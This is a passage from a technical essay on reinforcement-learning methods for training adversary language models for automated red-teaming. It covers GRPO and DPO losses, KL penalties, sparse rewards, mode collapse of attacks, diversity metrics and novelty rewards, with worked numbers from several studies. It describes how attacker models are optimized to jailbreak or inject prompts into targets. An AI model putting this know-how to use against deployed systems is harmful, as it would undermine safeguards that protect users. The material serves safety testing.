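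| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |

With 2 successes out of 16, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so a success gets 0.875/0.331 = +2.65 and a failure gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. With 12 successes, a success gets +0.58 and a failure gets −1.73. The strongest push on any single attack therefore rewards a rare success early in training, but later it punishes a rare failure, which may well be a new approach that has not worked yet.

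GRPO departs from the derivation in two ways. First, the group average includes the attack's own reward, which violates an assumption of the proof above. This is harmless because it only multiplies the average gradient by (K − 1)/K, or 15/16 here. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which matters more. This multiplies the advantages by about 3 for a goal with 2 successes but by 2 for a goal with 8, so goals on which the adversary nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds count for more than they do in the true gradient of average reward.

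AdvGRPO puts every turn of every conversation about a goal into one group, so a useful opening message can be penalized. If it earns 0.1 in a group whose average is 0.4, its score for success lowers its probability.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits the adversary's change only within each update, so a KL penalty limits its total drift by comparing it with the reference model. Many adversaries are trained by updating only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The reference model then needs no extra memory, because switching the adapter off recovers it.

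Calculating the exact divergence means summing over the whole vocabulary at every position. GRPO estimates it from the tokens in the attacks:

penalty = e^δ − δ − 1, where δ = ln( reference probability / current probability )

The average of e^δ over tokens drawn from the current policy is exactly 1, because the current probabilities cancel and the reference probabilities sum to 1. The e^δ and −1 terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the average of −δ, which is the KL divergence. Including these two terms prevents the estimate for any single token from being negative. A token with a current probability of 0.4 and a reference probability of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.193, and a token with equal probabilities has none. Tava points out that the estimate is only approximate after the first step of an update, because the tokens come from the adversary as it was before the update.

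The full GRPO loss is the clipped term plus β times this penalty. Tava sets β to 0.005, so the penalty for the token in the example adds about 0.001 to the loss, whereas advantages are often above 1. Some developers drop the penalty. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes RL-Hammer, an adversary for prompt injection, as using GRPO without it, and trains one such attacker per target to test its own defence.

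### Learning from a winner and a loser

All of these losses need a numerical score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only to know which of two attacks did better. It starts from the goal of maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence, for which the best possible policy has a known form: π(x) is proportional to the reference probability π₀(x) times e^(R(x)/β). Solving for the reward gives R(x) = β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) plus a constant that is the same for all attacks on one goal. Now assume that the judge prefers w to l with probability logistic(R(w) − R(l)), where logistic(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The constant cancels, and making the judge's observed choices as probable as possible means minimizing

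loss = −ln logistic( β × m ), where m = ln( π(w)/π₀(w) ) − ln( π(l)/π₀(l) )

At the start, the adversary equals the reference model, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with a strength proportional to 1 − logistic(βm), so the updates weaken as the adversary learns the preference. With β at 0.1, this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.27 by the time m reaches 10. At that point, the odds of the winner over the loser have grown 22,000-fold, which can come from making each of 55 tokens just 1.2 times as likely.

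Paulus and colleagues chose this kind of loss for AdvGame partly because language models are better at picking the worse of two replies than at scoring either one consistently. The loss also works when the attacks come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. The team generates attacks from a running average of recent versions of the adversary, and reports that this made training much more stable than using only the latest version. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the AdvGame team found GRPO unstable in this setting, though AdvGRPO's own runs were stable.

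However, a comparison records only which attack is better, not by how much. An attack that barely beats its rival is initially reinforced as strongly as one that succeeds completely, and when the two are equally bad, the judge's arbitrary choice still changes the adversary's weights. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the winner's probability falls, provided the loser's falls faster.

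### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO has the opposite weakness. If all 16 attacks in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing from that group. If each attack on a goal succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks is mixed, with both successes and failures, is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) averages this chance over all goals to measure how much the adversary can learn from a batch. At a 4% success rate, 52% of groups of 16 fail completely and 48% are mixed.

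The measured share of groups with a signal is lower still. Across three training runs, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that this share rose from 0.39 to 0.89 while the median success rate rose from 4.2% to 40.1%. If all goals were equally hard, those success rates would give shares of 0.50 and almost exactly 1.

Unequal difficulty is the likely explanation. Raising a goal's success rate from 4% to 8% increases its chance of a mixed group by 0.26, from 0.48 to 0.74, while lowering the rate from 4% to zero reduces that chance by 0.48. If half the goals are at 8% and half at zero, the average success rate is still 4%, but only 37% of groups are mixed, close to what Tava saw. The chance of a mixed group is a concave function of the success rate, so spreading out the difficulty without changing the average always lowers the share of mixed groups.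 The later figure of 0.89 would follow if about one goal in nine almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

Larger groups help. With 64 attacks per goal and a 4% success rate, 93% of groups would be mixed, but this would require four times as many calls to the target.

A remedy that takes less compute is to raise the adversary's success rate before reinforcement learning begins. In the 2022 experiment, the supervised warm start raised it from 3.7% to 8.7%. That experiment didn't use groups, but in groups of 16 the same improvement would raise the share of mixed groups from 45% to 77%. AdvGRPO first trains its adversary on single messages, then continues training it on conversations.

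A warm start doesn't help if the adversary still never succeeds. Tava's batches contain 96 goals with 16 attacks each. At a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one batch in seven would contain any successes. Yin and colleagues therefore train against a series of increasingly robust targets and, before each stage, freeze the adversary and check that it sometimes beats the next target. They need the check because ordering the targets from weak to strong doesn't guarantee that the adversary will ever beat the next one. The check takes far less compute than a failed training run.

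### Softer rewards for rare success

Developers can also give partial credit to attacks that fail against the real target. RL-Hammer does this by attacking a weaker model alongside the real target. The version that *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes uses groups of eight attacks. Each attack earns 3 points for beating the real target and 1 for beating the weaker model, so an attack that beats both earns 4.

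GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps here, because it lets partial credit drive the update when no attack beats both models and nearly removes its effect once one does. Suppose two of the eight attacks beat only the weaker model and the rest beat neither. The two each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had beaten both models. If a third attack then beats both, it gets +2.50, the two partial successes drop to +0.19 and the failures stay at −0.58. The risk is that what works on an undefended model may have little to do with what works on a defended one. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, suspect that this mismatch explains why RL-Hammer did worse than their own method.

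*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, which is built for the same kind of attack but uses a separate language model's judgment in place of a second target. This model compares each new attack with the best one so far, and the probability it assigns to the new one being better becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can earn different rewards. Chen and colleagues reduce the weight of this term as training progresses so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for real success. Early in training, though, all the attacks in a group may fail with comparison scores between 0.48 and 0.52. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns those tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and the adversary learns from the second model's guesses about the target as strongly as it would from real differences in success.

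PISmith changes the update rather than the reward. When a group's success rate is below a threshold, the algorithm multiplies the advantages of its successes by a factor that grows as successes become rarer, up to about 5. For example, if the threshold were 25%, the advantage of a single success among 16 attacks would be multiplied by 4, from 3.87 to 15.5.

Yin and colleagues' better argument for the multiplier is that a failure rules out only one wording among countless others, whereas a success reveals something that works. They also argue that the many failures dilute the few successes, but this can't be true of total weight, because one success at +3.87 exactly balances fifteen failures at −0.26, as the table of group advantages shows. The multiplier is meant to break that balance, so the update leans towards whatever happened to succeed, including lucky accidents and the judge's mistakes.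 Against one defended model, plain GRPO's average reward stayed near zero while PISmith's climbed steadily. PISmith also adds a bonus for varied token choices, but Yin and colleagues report that the bonus was not enough without the multiplier.

### Length, warm-up and caps

GRPO as first published averages the loss over the tokens of each attack before averaging over attacks, so the push on each token depends on the attack's length. A failed attack with an advantage of −0.38 pushes down each of its tokens by 0.0076 if it is 50 tokens long, but by only 0.0019 if it is 200 tokens long. Successful attacks are likewise reinforced more per token when they are short, but early in training most attacks fail, so the overall drift is towards longer attacks.

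In the derivation of REINFORCE, the log-probability of an attack is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so dividing by the attack's length was the error. Tava therefore divides every attack's sum by the same constant, which only rescales the step. The constant is 300, the maximum number of tokens the adversary may write. AdvGRPO gets much the same effect by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch.

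Even so, Tava's attacks grew longer in all three runs, with the average length rising from 217 to 410 characters, from 222 to 258, and from 209 to 431. The constant removes a bias in the arithmetic, but not any real advantage that longer attacks may have with the target or the judge.

Tava's optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, the estimate comes from a single gradient, so AdamW divides that gradient by its own size and every weight moves by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Shrinking the whole gradient beforehand, a common precaution, makes almost no difference on that step. Tava starts each update with a fresh optimizer, so the problem recurs every time. To limit these early steps, Tava uses warm-up, raising the learning rate to its full value over the first four steps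 of every update.

Tava also limits how much the adversary can learn from one batch. From the 1,536 attacks in a batch, the algorithm randomly selects at most 512 with a nonzero advantage and uses eight per step, so the adversary takes at most 64 steps before it has to write new attacks. If fewer than 64 attacks have a nonzero advantage, the algorithm skips the update, because a few lucky successes are a poor guide. Discarding usable attacks didn't skew the training data. In the three runs, the mix of attack types among the selected attacks differed from that of all the usable ones by 1.6 percentage points on average.

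### Several rewards at once

Adversaries often have more than one reward. AdvGRPO, for example, scores both the target's reply and the adversary's own writing. Adding the scores before calculating the group advantage loses information. Suppose a group has two attacks, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the first attack scores 0 on both and the second scores 1 on only one, the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages are the same if the second attack scores 1 on both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two cases.

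*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate group advantage for each reward, then adds them. The second attack now gets +1 for earning one reward and +2 for earning both. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger in a group of two.) A final step rescales the totals across the batch so that extra rewards don't enlarge the update. Training occasionally failed without this step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the rest of the loss is the same as in GRPO.

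A group of four attacks shows how this affects an adversary. The reply score has a weight of 1 and the writing score a weight of 0.5, as in AdvGRPO.

| Reply score | Writing score | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.05 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.95 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.95 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | +1.05 | +1.5 |

When the algorithm adds the scores first, the writing score has little effect because it varies much less than the reply score. Normalizing each score separately gives the writing score the influence that its weight of 0.5 implies, but it can also amplify noise. In the last column, a writing gap of only 0.1, which may be just noise in the judge's grading, separates two successful attacks by a full point. With equal weights, a well-written failure and a less well-written success would both score 0.

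Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, weights alone often can't enforce priorities, because the model still optimizes the easy one. They instead give the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold. For an adversary, that would mean ignoring the writing score until the attack works, which makes sense late in training but would remove the only signal available at the start. Their experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming. The evidence from adversaries comes mainly from AdvGRPO, where targets trained without the separate normalization were less safe on average.

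### Warning signs

Unusually large values of the average KL penalty, measured before weighting, or of the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, are early signs that an update has gone wrong. In Tava's later experiment, the average KL stayed below 3 in most updates. But in one run it reached 192 at the first update and 2,562 at the second, with gradient norms of 693 and 10,178. In another run it spiked to 390 at the second update and to 979 as late as the eighteenth. These spikes occurred even though clipping, warm-up, the cap on attacks and the KL penalty were all in use.

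The penalty's formula suggests a cause for such a spike. The penalty grows slowly when the adversary makes a token more likely than the reference model does, reaching only about 8 for a 10,000-fold increase. When the adversary makes a token less likely, the penalty grows in proportion to the factor, so a 10,000-fold decrease gives a penalty of nearly 10,000. If the log uses the same estimate, an average in the hundreds can only come from tokens that the adversary wrote before the update and that the update then made almost impossible. The gradient of the penalty grows by the same factor. Even at a weight of 0.005, a token with a 10,000-fold decrease pulls the adversary back towards the reference model with a strength of about 50, far more than any advantage in the group table. This would explain why the two warning signs appear together. In Tava's runs, the KL did come down again after each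 spike.

Spikes can occur by chance. Two of the runs had identical settings and the same random seed up to their second update, but generated different texts. At the first update, one had an average KL of 2.23 and a gradient norm of 6, while the other had the 192 and 693 reported above. A third run used half the learning rate, and its KL stayed at or below 1.2 for the first 19 updates. It also learned more slowly than the run that differed only in learning rate. Its attacks succeeded against the original target 16% of the time halfway through and 53% at the end, compared with 50% and 84% for the other run. With one run per setting, it is hard to say how much the lower learning rate accounts for the low KL.

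## Why trained adversaries repeat the same attack, and how to measure it

Even when training is stable, it tends to narrow an adversary's attacks, as it did when Gopher's adversary settled on questions about invisibility. Much of this follows from the objective. The average reward weights each attack by how often the adversary uses it, so it is highest when the adversary uses only the attack with the highest reward. If one type of attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, every shift towards the first raises the average. The objective doesn't reward keeping the second type, although a developer would want to know about both.

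If two attacks earn the same reward, the average reward is the same whichever one the model uses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that repeats one successful text forever scores the same as a model that produces every successful text.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty breaks such ties and, in principle, keeps some weight on the weaker attacks. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one attack to another can't help. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof that R(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) must then be the same for every attack. Rearranged, this is the formula from which DPO starts:

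π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(R(x)/β)

Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists had derived it by 2007, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

If the untrained adversary is equally likely to write either of the two types above, the reference probabilities cancel, and the odds of the better type over the worse one are e^(0.1/β).

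| KL weight β | Odds of the better type | Its share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |

Cutting β tenfold raises the odds to the tenth power, so a modest difference in success becomes a near-total preference.

When two attacks earn the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the untrained adversary writes one kind of attack a hundred times as often as another that works equally well, the ideal trained adversary does too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe this as a second cause of repetition in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

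### How real training departs from the ideal

GRPO changes these numbers in two ways. First, it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.5 at such success rates, so the gap of 0.1 acts like a gap of 0.2 and the better type gains even more. Second, its penalty has the opposite effect. GRPO's estimate of the penalty is right on average, but the estimate's average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, from the reference model to the adversary, which heavily penalizes the adversary for abandoning anything the reference model still does. With the original gap of 0.1 and β at 0.01, the worse type would keep about 5% of the attacks instead of almost none. The attacks would still be heavily concentrated in the better type, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn that reversing the divergence doesn't reliably produce variety.

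The table assumes that every attack of the better type has a 60% chance of success. But some targets always give the same answer to the same text, so the 60% is instead the share of that type's wordings that work. An ideal adversary would learn which wordings work, drop the others, and keep the successful ones in their original proportions. The two types would then appear in a ratio of 60 to 50, or about 55% to 45%, for every β in the table. The collapse returns if the adversary can't tell good wordings from bad ones and can adjust only how often it uses each type.

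Dymetman shows the effect of such a limitation in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text is valid if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts are valid, but the model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't enforce the match directly. It can, however, repeat one token three times. At β = 0.2, the three texts of this kind have 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, a single text has 97%. The ideal distribution would give about half its probability to the other six valid texts, which the model rarely produces. Even a version that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed at small β when Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent.

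The path of training matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the odds of two outcomes change when a simple model follows the gradient of average reward. The logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

where p is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. Suppose the adversary uses one infallible attack 20% of the time, another infallible attack 10% of the time, and attacks that always fail the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so both good attacks have an advantage of 0.7. But the first gets a push of 0.14 and the second only 0.07, and the more common attack pulls ahead although it is no better. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. In this example, though, the drift slows down as the failures disappear, because both advantages shrink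 towards zero. Their formula also leaves out the KL penalty, which resists the drift.

A stronger penalty can reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On one task, the strongest penalty kept the model's diversity near its initial level, and the model still solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On a mathematical task, the same weight cut the share of problems solved to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier solutions instead.

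### What the diversity measures miss

Self-BLEU, which the 2022 experiment used, counts shared word sequences, so it detects when an adversary copies its own sentences but not when it rewords the same idea. In a test of AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave one adversary a bonus for varied token choices. Its Self-BLEU fell from 0.42 to 0.30, a clear gain in variety by that measure, but when they read the attacks, they found that the adversary had mostly replaced one fictional pretext with a somewhat wider range of fictional and professional ones.

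Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the cosine distance is one minus the similarity. In the same test, the average distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.34.

Embedding similarity depends much more on an attack's goal than on its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) measured this by pairing attacks that shared a goal, a strategy or both. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, pairs that shared both had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for pairs that shared only the goal and 0.35 for pairs that shared only the strategy. An adversary could therefore look varied simply because its developers assigned it varied goals.

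Strategy labels address this by sorting attacks into categories such as role play or hypothetical framing. A developer can interpret the results directly, but they depend on how the categories are defined. An adversary can use five strategies equally often and still repeat a single template for each, with the same persona and required output format every time. Many attacks also combine strategies, which a system that allows only one label per attack can't record.

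Tava measures attack diversity retention. For each goal, it computes the average embedding distance between the attacks written for that goal. It then adds up these averages over all goals and divides the total by the same total for the untrained adversary. If the average distance falls from 0.228 to 0.137, retention is 0.60. A value of 1 means no change, and values above 1 mean that the attacks have become more varied.

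Comparing attacks only within a goal stops the choice of goals from inflating the result. But the measure is relative, so an adversary that started out repetitive can score 1 by staying that way. The measure also responds weakly to changes in strategy, because the embedding model does. In the figures from Song and colleagues, attacks on one goal are about 0.35 apart when their strategies differ and 0.28 apart when they don't, so an adversary that went from a different strategy in every attack to a single strategy throughout would keep 81% of its spread. With the other embedding model and list of strategies they tried, it would keep as little as 71%. Tava used a different embedding model, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that an adversary with a retained spread of 0.75 could have lost all its strategic variety, and that much lower values mean the attacks within each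 strategy have also become more alike.

### Three runs with the same result

Tava published two studies in November 2026. In the first, Tava aimed to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen in AdvGRPO, using a simpler reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The adversary was Qwen2.5-14B, the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini, and the judge was a classifier. Tava trained both the adversary and the target, updating the target once after every two adversary updates.

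To track progress, Tava had the adversary write eight attacks for each of 26 goals it never trained on, and scored them against the original target so that changes in the target's defences would not affect the success figures. Before training, Tava decided to call the attacks less diverse only if the whole 95% interval for the retained spread was below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. The table gives the results for the three runs in order.

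| Adversary updates | Retained spread | Goals achieved by the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. The first run's success rate fell from 92% to 85%, a difference of only two goals out of 26. By the end, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on every goal in every run, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

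In two runs the spread first rose, to 1.41 after one update and to 1.66 after two, before it declined. Near-duplicates, which Tava defined as pairs with a similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. Most of the lost variety therefore came from attacks growing more alike without becoming near-duplicates.

By strategy label, hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained adversaries' 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. At the final update, however, its share was 79% in one run and only 32% in another, where three other strategies had substantial shares, although both runs had lost about the same amount of spread. The labels come from the same embedding model as the distances, so they are not independent evidence, but they show that adversaries can lose much of their variety and still use a balanced mix of strategies.

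Attack length complicates the comparison because the trained adversaries wrote longer attacks, and longer attacks on the same goal had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75. The attacks still narrowed, but it is less certain that they narrowed by more than a quarter.

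Tava also decided to end training, partly because of budget, after seeing the retained spread fall below the threshold in every run. Stopping then makes the result look stronger than it is. The training batches give the result some support, since they covered 96 other goals with far more attacks, and their spread fell to between 0.66 and 0.69 of its level in the first batch.

### A frozen target and a slower adversary

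The first study had no baseline for co-training. In the follow-up, Tava ran three versions from the same seed: co-training as before, a frozen target, and co-training with the adversary's learning rate halved. An iteration is one batch of attacks and the adversary update that follows.

| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained spread, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
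| Retained spread, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

On this evidence, updating the target during training delays the narrowing of attacks. Halfway through, it seems to preserve variety very well, but by the end the difference between the co-trained and frozen-target runs has almost disappeared, and its 95% interval includes zero. By contrast, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that co-training kept Self-RedTeam's attacks more varied than training against a fixed target did.

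The size of the delay is also uncertain, because the new co-trained run was unusually varied. Its retained spread at iteration 12 was 0.891, compared with 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 for the three runs of the first study. The frozen run is still well below the average of all four, 0.76, but the gap is 0.27 instead of the 0.40 between it and the new co-trained run in the table.

The slower adversary had made less progress, which could explain its greater variety. Tava therefore compared the runs at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the average retained spread was 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen target and 0.75 with the lower learning rate. These averages, each from at most four checkpoints, give no sign that a lower learning rate produces more variety at the same success rate.

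### Six possible causes

Tava considered six ways in which the loop could have produced the narrowing.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | What the runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts | The target learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Attacks narrowed without any adaptation, and sooner |
| Some attacks work better | The adversary follows an existing difference in success | The difference appeared in every run, but its source is unknown |
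| Updates reinforce success | Successful attacks become likelier, so the next batch contains more of them | The records fit, but nobody measured the effect directly |
| The cap on training data | The 512 attacks chosen for an update over-represent some kinds | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest |
| A few huge updates | One large step pushes the adversary into a narrow region | The slower run had only small updates and still narrowed |
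| The measure is misleading | Longer attacks look more alike to the embedding model | Length explains part of the fall |

Very large updates may still have made the narrowing start earlier, since the run with the largest early spikes narrowed first. Lucky single successes, which GRPO rewards heavily, are a less likely explanation. In the first study's runs, groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates but at most 8% in the last three, yet the attacks kept narrowing.

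This leaves the second and third causes, which would work together. Some attacks succeed more often, and each update then makes them more common.

The best evidence is that successful attacks were already more alike than the pool they came from. Tava compared the average distance between successful attacks with the average distance between all valid attacks on the same goals. The successful attacks were closer together after each of the 72 updates in the first study, including the first. In the follow-up, the ratio of the successful attacks' average distance to that of all valid attacks stayed between 0.70 and 0.93. A random subset has, on average, the same average distance as the whole pool, so the small number of successes doesn't explain the difference. An update that makes successful attacks more probable would therefore narrow the adversary's range of attacks each time. However, the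 72 comparisons come from only three runs and are far from independent.

The difference in success also persisted from one iteration to the next. For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous batch. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than if it had failed. This held in all three runs, and it also held right after the target was updated, when one would expect old successes to stop working. The updates were short, about 12 optimizer steps each, and may have been too weak to change which attacks worked.

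One pattern, recognisable by its opening words, came to dominate the attacks. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks around iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. With the frozen target, it was already at 66% by iteration 12. Attacks with the common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others. Late in the co-trained run, they succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, close to the rates for the two types in the worked example. The adversary had almost stopped using the other attacks, even though they worked about half the time.

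The advantages in the co-trained run show how this could happen. Between iterations 9 and 14, attacks with the common opening had an average advantage of +0.07 to +0.28, so training favoured them. After iteration 17 their average was near zero, while other attacks averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so once one pattern makes up most of a group, the baseline is close to that pattern's success rate. Attacks that succeed slightly less often then lose probability, even if they work well.

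Attack length explains part of the decline, but how much varies between runs. At iteration 24, adjusting for length raised the retained spread from 0.552 to 0.68 with co-training, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen target, and from 0.705 to 0.84 with the lower learning rate. The last adjustment removes nearly half of the decline. But most pairs of attacks were in the longest band, which leaves little to compare, and the correction is unstable. It added only about 0.02, instead of 0.13, on a fresh set of attacks from the same co-trained adversary.

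### Testing the causal claim

The follow-up ran each version once. The co-trained and frozen runs already differed by 0.16 in retained spread at iteration 2, before their settings diverged. The 95% intervals measure variation between goals, not between seeds. Tava had chosen the iteration 12 comparison in advance, but the extension to iteration 24 and the analyses of causes were exploratory.

All of these results also depend on one judge and one embedding model. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain framing, the adversary would converge on that framing even if the target's replies were no more harmful than before. Checking the labels with human raters and a second judge would test for this. Scoring the same attacks against a different target would show whether the repeated pattern exploits a weakness specific to Phi-4-mini. Repeating the measurement with a second embedding model would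 show how much of the measured drop in spread is real.

Tava has data on which attacks earned a positive advantage and which attacks appeared in the next batch, but not on whether the update made the attacks with a positive advantage more probable. In the first study's runs, how over-represented a strategy was among successful attacks hardly predicted whether its share would grow in the next batch, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. In the follow-up, the correlations were higher, from 0.30 to 0.65. Measuring the update's effect directly would require recording the probability the adversary assigns to each attack in a fixed set before and after every update.

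Even that would not show that the reward causes the narrowing, because the reward was the same in every run. Testing this would require changing the reward, for instance by adding a term for attacks that differ from one another, and running both versions over several seeds. If the changed reward kept the attacks varied at the same success rate, the success-only reward would be the likely cause of the narrowing.

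## Keeping the attacks varied

Rewarding an adversary only for success does nothing to preserve attacks that work slightly less well than its best one. Developers can encourage variety by rewarding novelty, assigning the adversary varied goals, training it to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward, or trying to keep its choice of tokens random.

### Rewards for novelty

The simplest novelty reward compares the attacks in a batch with one another. Casper, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), where they trained one GPT-2 model to draw toxic text out of a larger one. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the larger model's text was toxic with the cosine distances between the prompts in the batch. In two runs, an average of 31% of the resulting texts were toxic, compared with under 1% when the larger model wrote unprompted.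 Without the distance term, the adversary wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them worked.

The adversary was rewarded only for success, yet it settled on prompts that never succeeded. This is probably because one classifier supplied the reward and another counted the successes, so the adversary may have found text that only the first scored as a success.

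The comparison covers only attacks within a batch, so an adversary can earn the full bonus by producing the same dozen dissimilar attacks in every batch. Even with the distance term, the adversaries kept to narrow themes. Casper and colleagues published five example prompts from each of two runs. All five from one run mention women, and all five from the other begin with the word "man".

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* added the memory. It compares each new attack with all the attacks the adversary has written since training began, and the adversary maximizes

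success reward − β × KL penalty + λ₀ × entropy bonus + λ₁ × B₁ + λ₂ × B₂

B₁ is minus the attack's Self-BLEU score against the earlier attacks, and B₂ is minus its cosine similarity to them. Repeating an attack lowers its bonus, so training favors new ones. Against models trained to follow instructions, this adversary found more successful and more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Neither changing the KL weight nor raising the sampling temperature (which flattens the token probabilities) matched it in both success and variety.

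Those results cover every attack written during training, not just those of the finished adversary. That is a fair way to judge a method that keeps moving on to new attacks, but an adversary that is repetitive at any given moment could still produce varied attacks over the whole of training. Some of the successes also look doubtful. The method found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, but some of the published examples look like classifier mistakes. In one, the model replied that children can't give their parents any form of support, which is strange but hardly toxic, and the classifier gave it an 85% probability of toxicity.

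As Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT*, the memory also becomes less useful as it grows. Suppose the adversary has written 10,000 attacks and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. If it repeats the new attack 100 times, the average similarity to the whole history rises only to 0.11, so the repeated attack still looks novel. *DiveR-CT* instead averages over the k most similar past attacks. If k is 10, ten repetitions raise the similarity from 0.1 to 1.

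Their other change is to stop maximizing success. A developer has little reason to prefer an attack that the judge scores at 0.96 to one that it scores at 0.83, so DiveR-CT only requires the average harm score to reach a threshold, d. The adversary maximizes

novelty + λ × (harm score − d)

where novelty stands for the diversity terms together. The weight λ rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls towards zero once the average is above it. A similar constraint keeps the text from becoming gibberish. Zhao and colleagues report more varied attacks than the curiosity method at several levels of success, and less over-optimization of the judge's score. Against a more resistant Llama model, the curiosity method's fixed weights led to a steep fall in success, which the adjustable weight avoided.

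However, the threshold applies to the average score, not to each attack. If d is 0.7, the adversary can meet it with 70% of attacks scoring 1 and 30% scoring 0, and the failed attacks still earn novelty reward.

### When novelty pays for failure

Any reward that adds novelty to success has this problem if the novelty weight is too high. In this example, a GRPO group has four attacks, each with a success reward of 0 or 1 and a novelty score between 0 and 1. The last three columns show each attack's advantage with a novelty weight of 0.5, with a novelty weight of 2, and with the two scores multiplied instead of added.

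| Attack | Success | Novelty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, works | 1 | 0.1 | +0.56 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Familiar, fails | 0 | 0.1 | −1.30 | −1.38 | −0.66 |
| Unusual, works | 1 | 0.9 | +1.30 | +1.38 | +1.72 |
| Unusual, fails | 0 | 0.9 | −0.56 | +0.32 | −0.66 |

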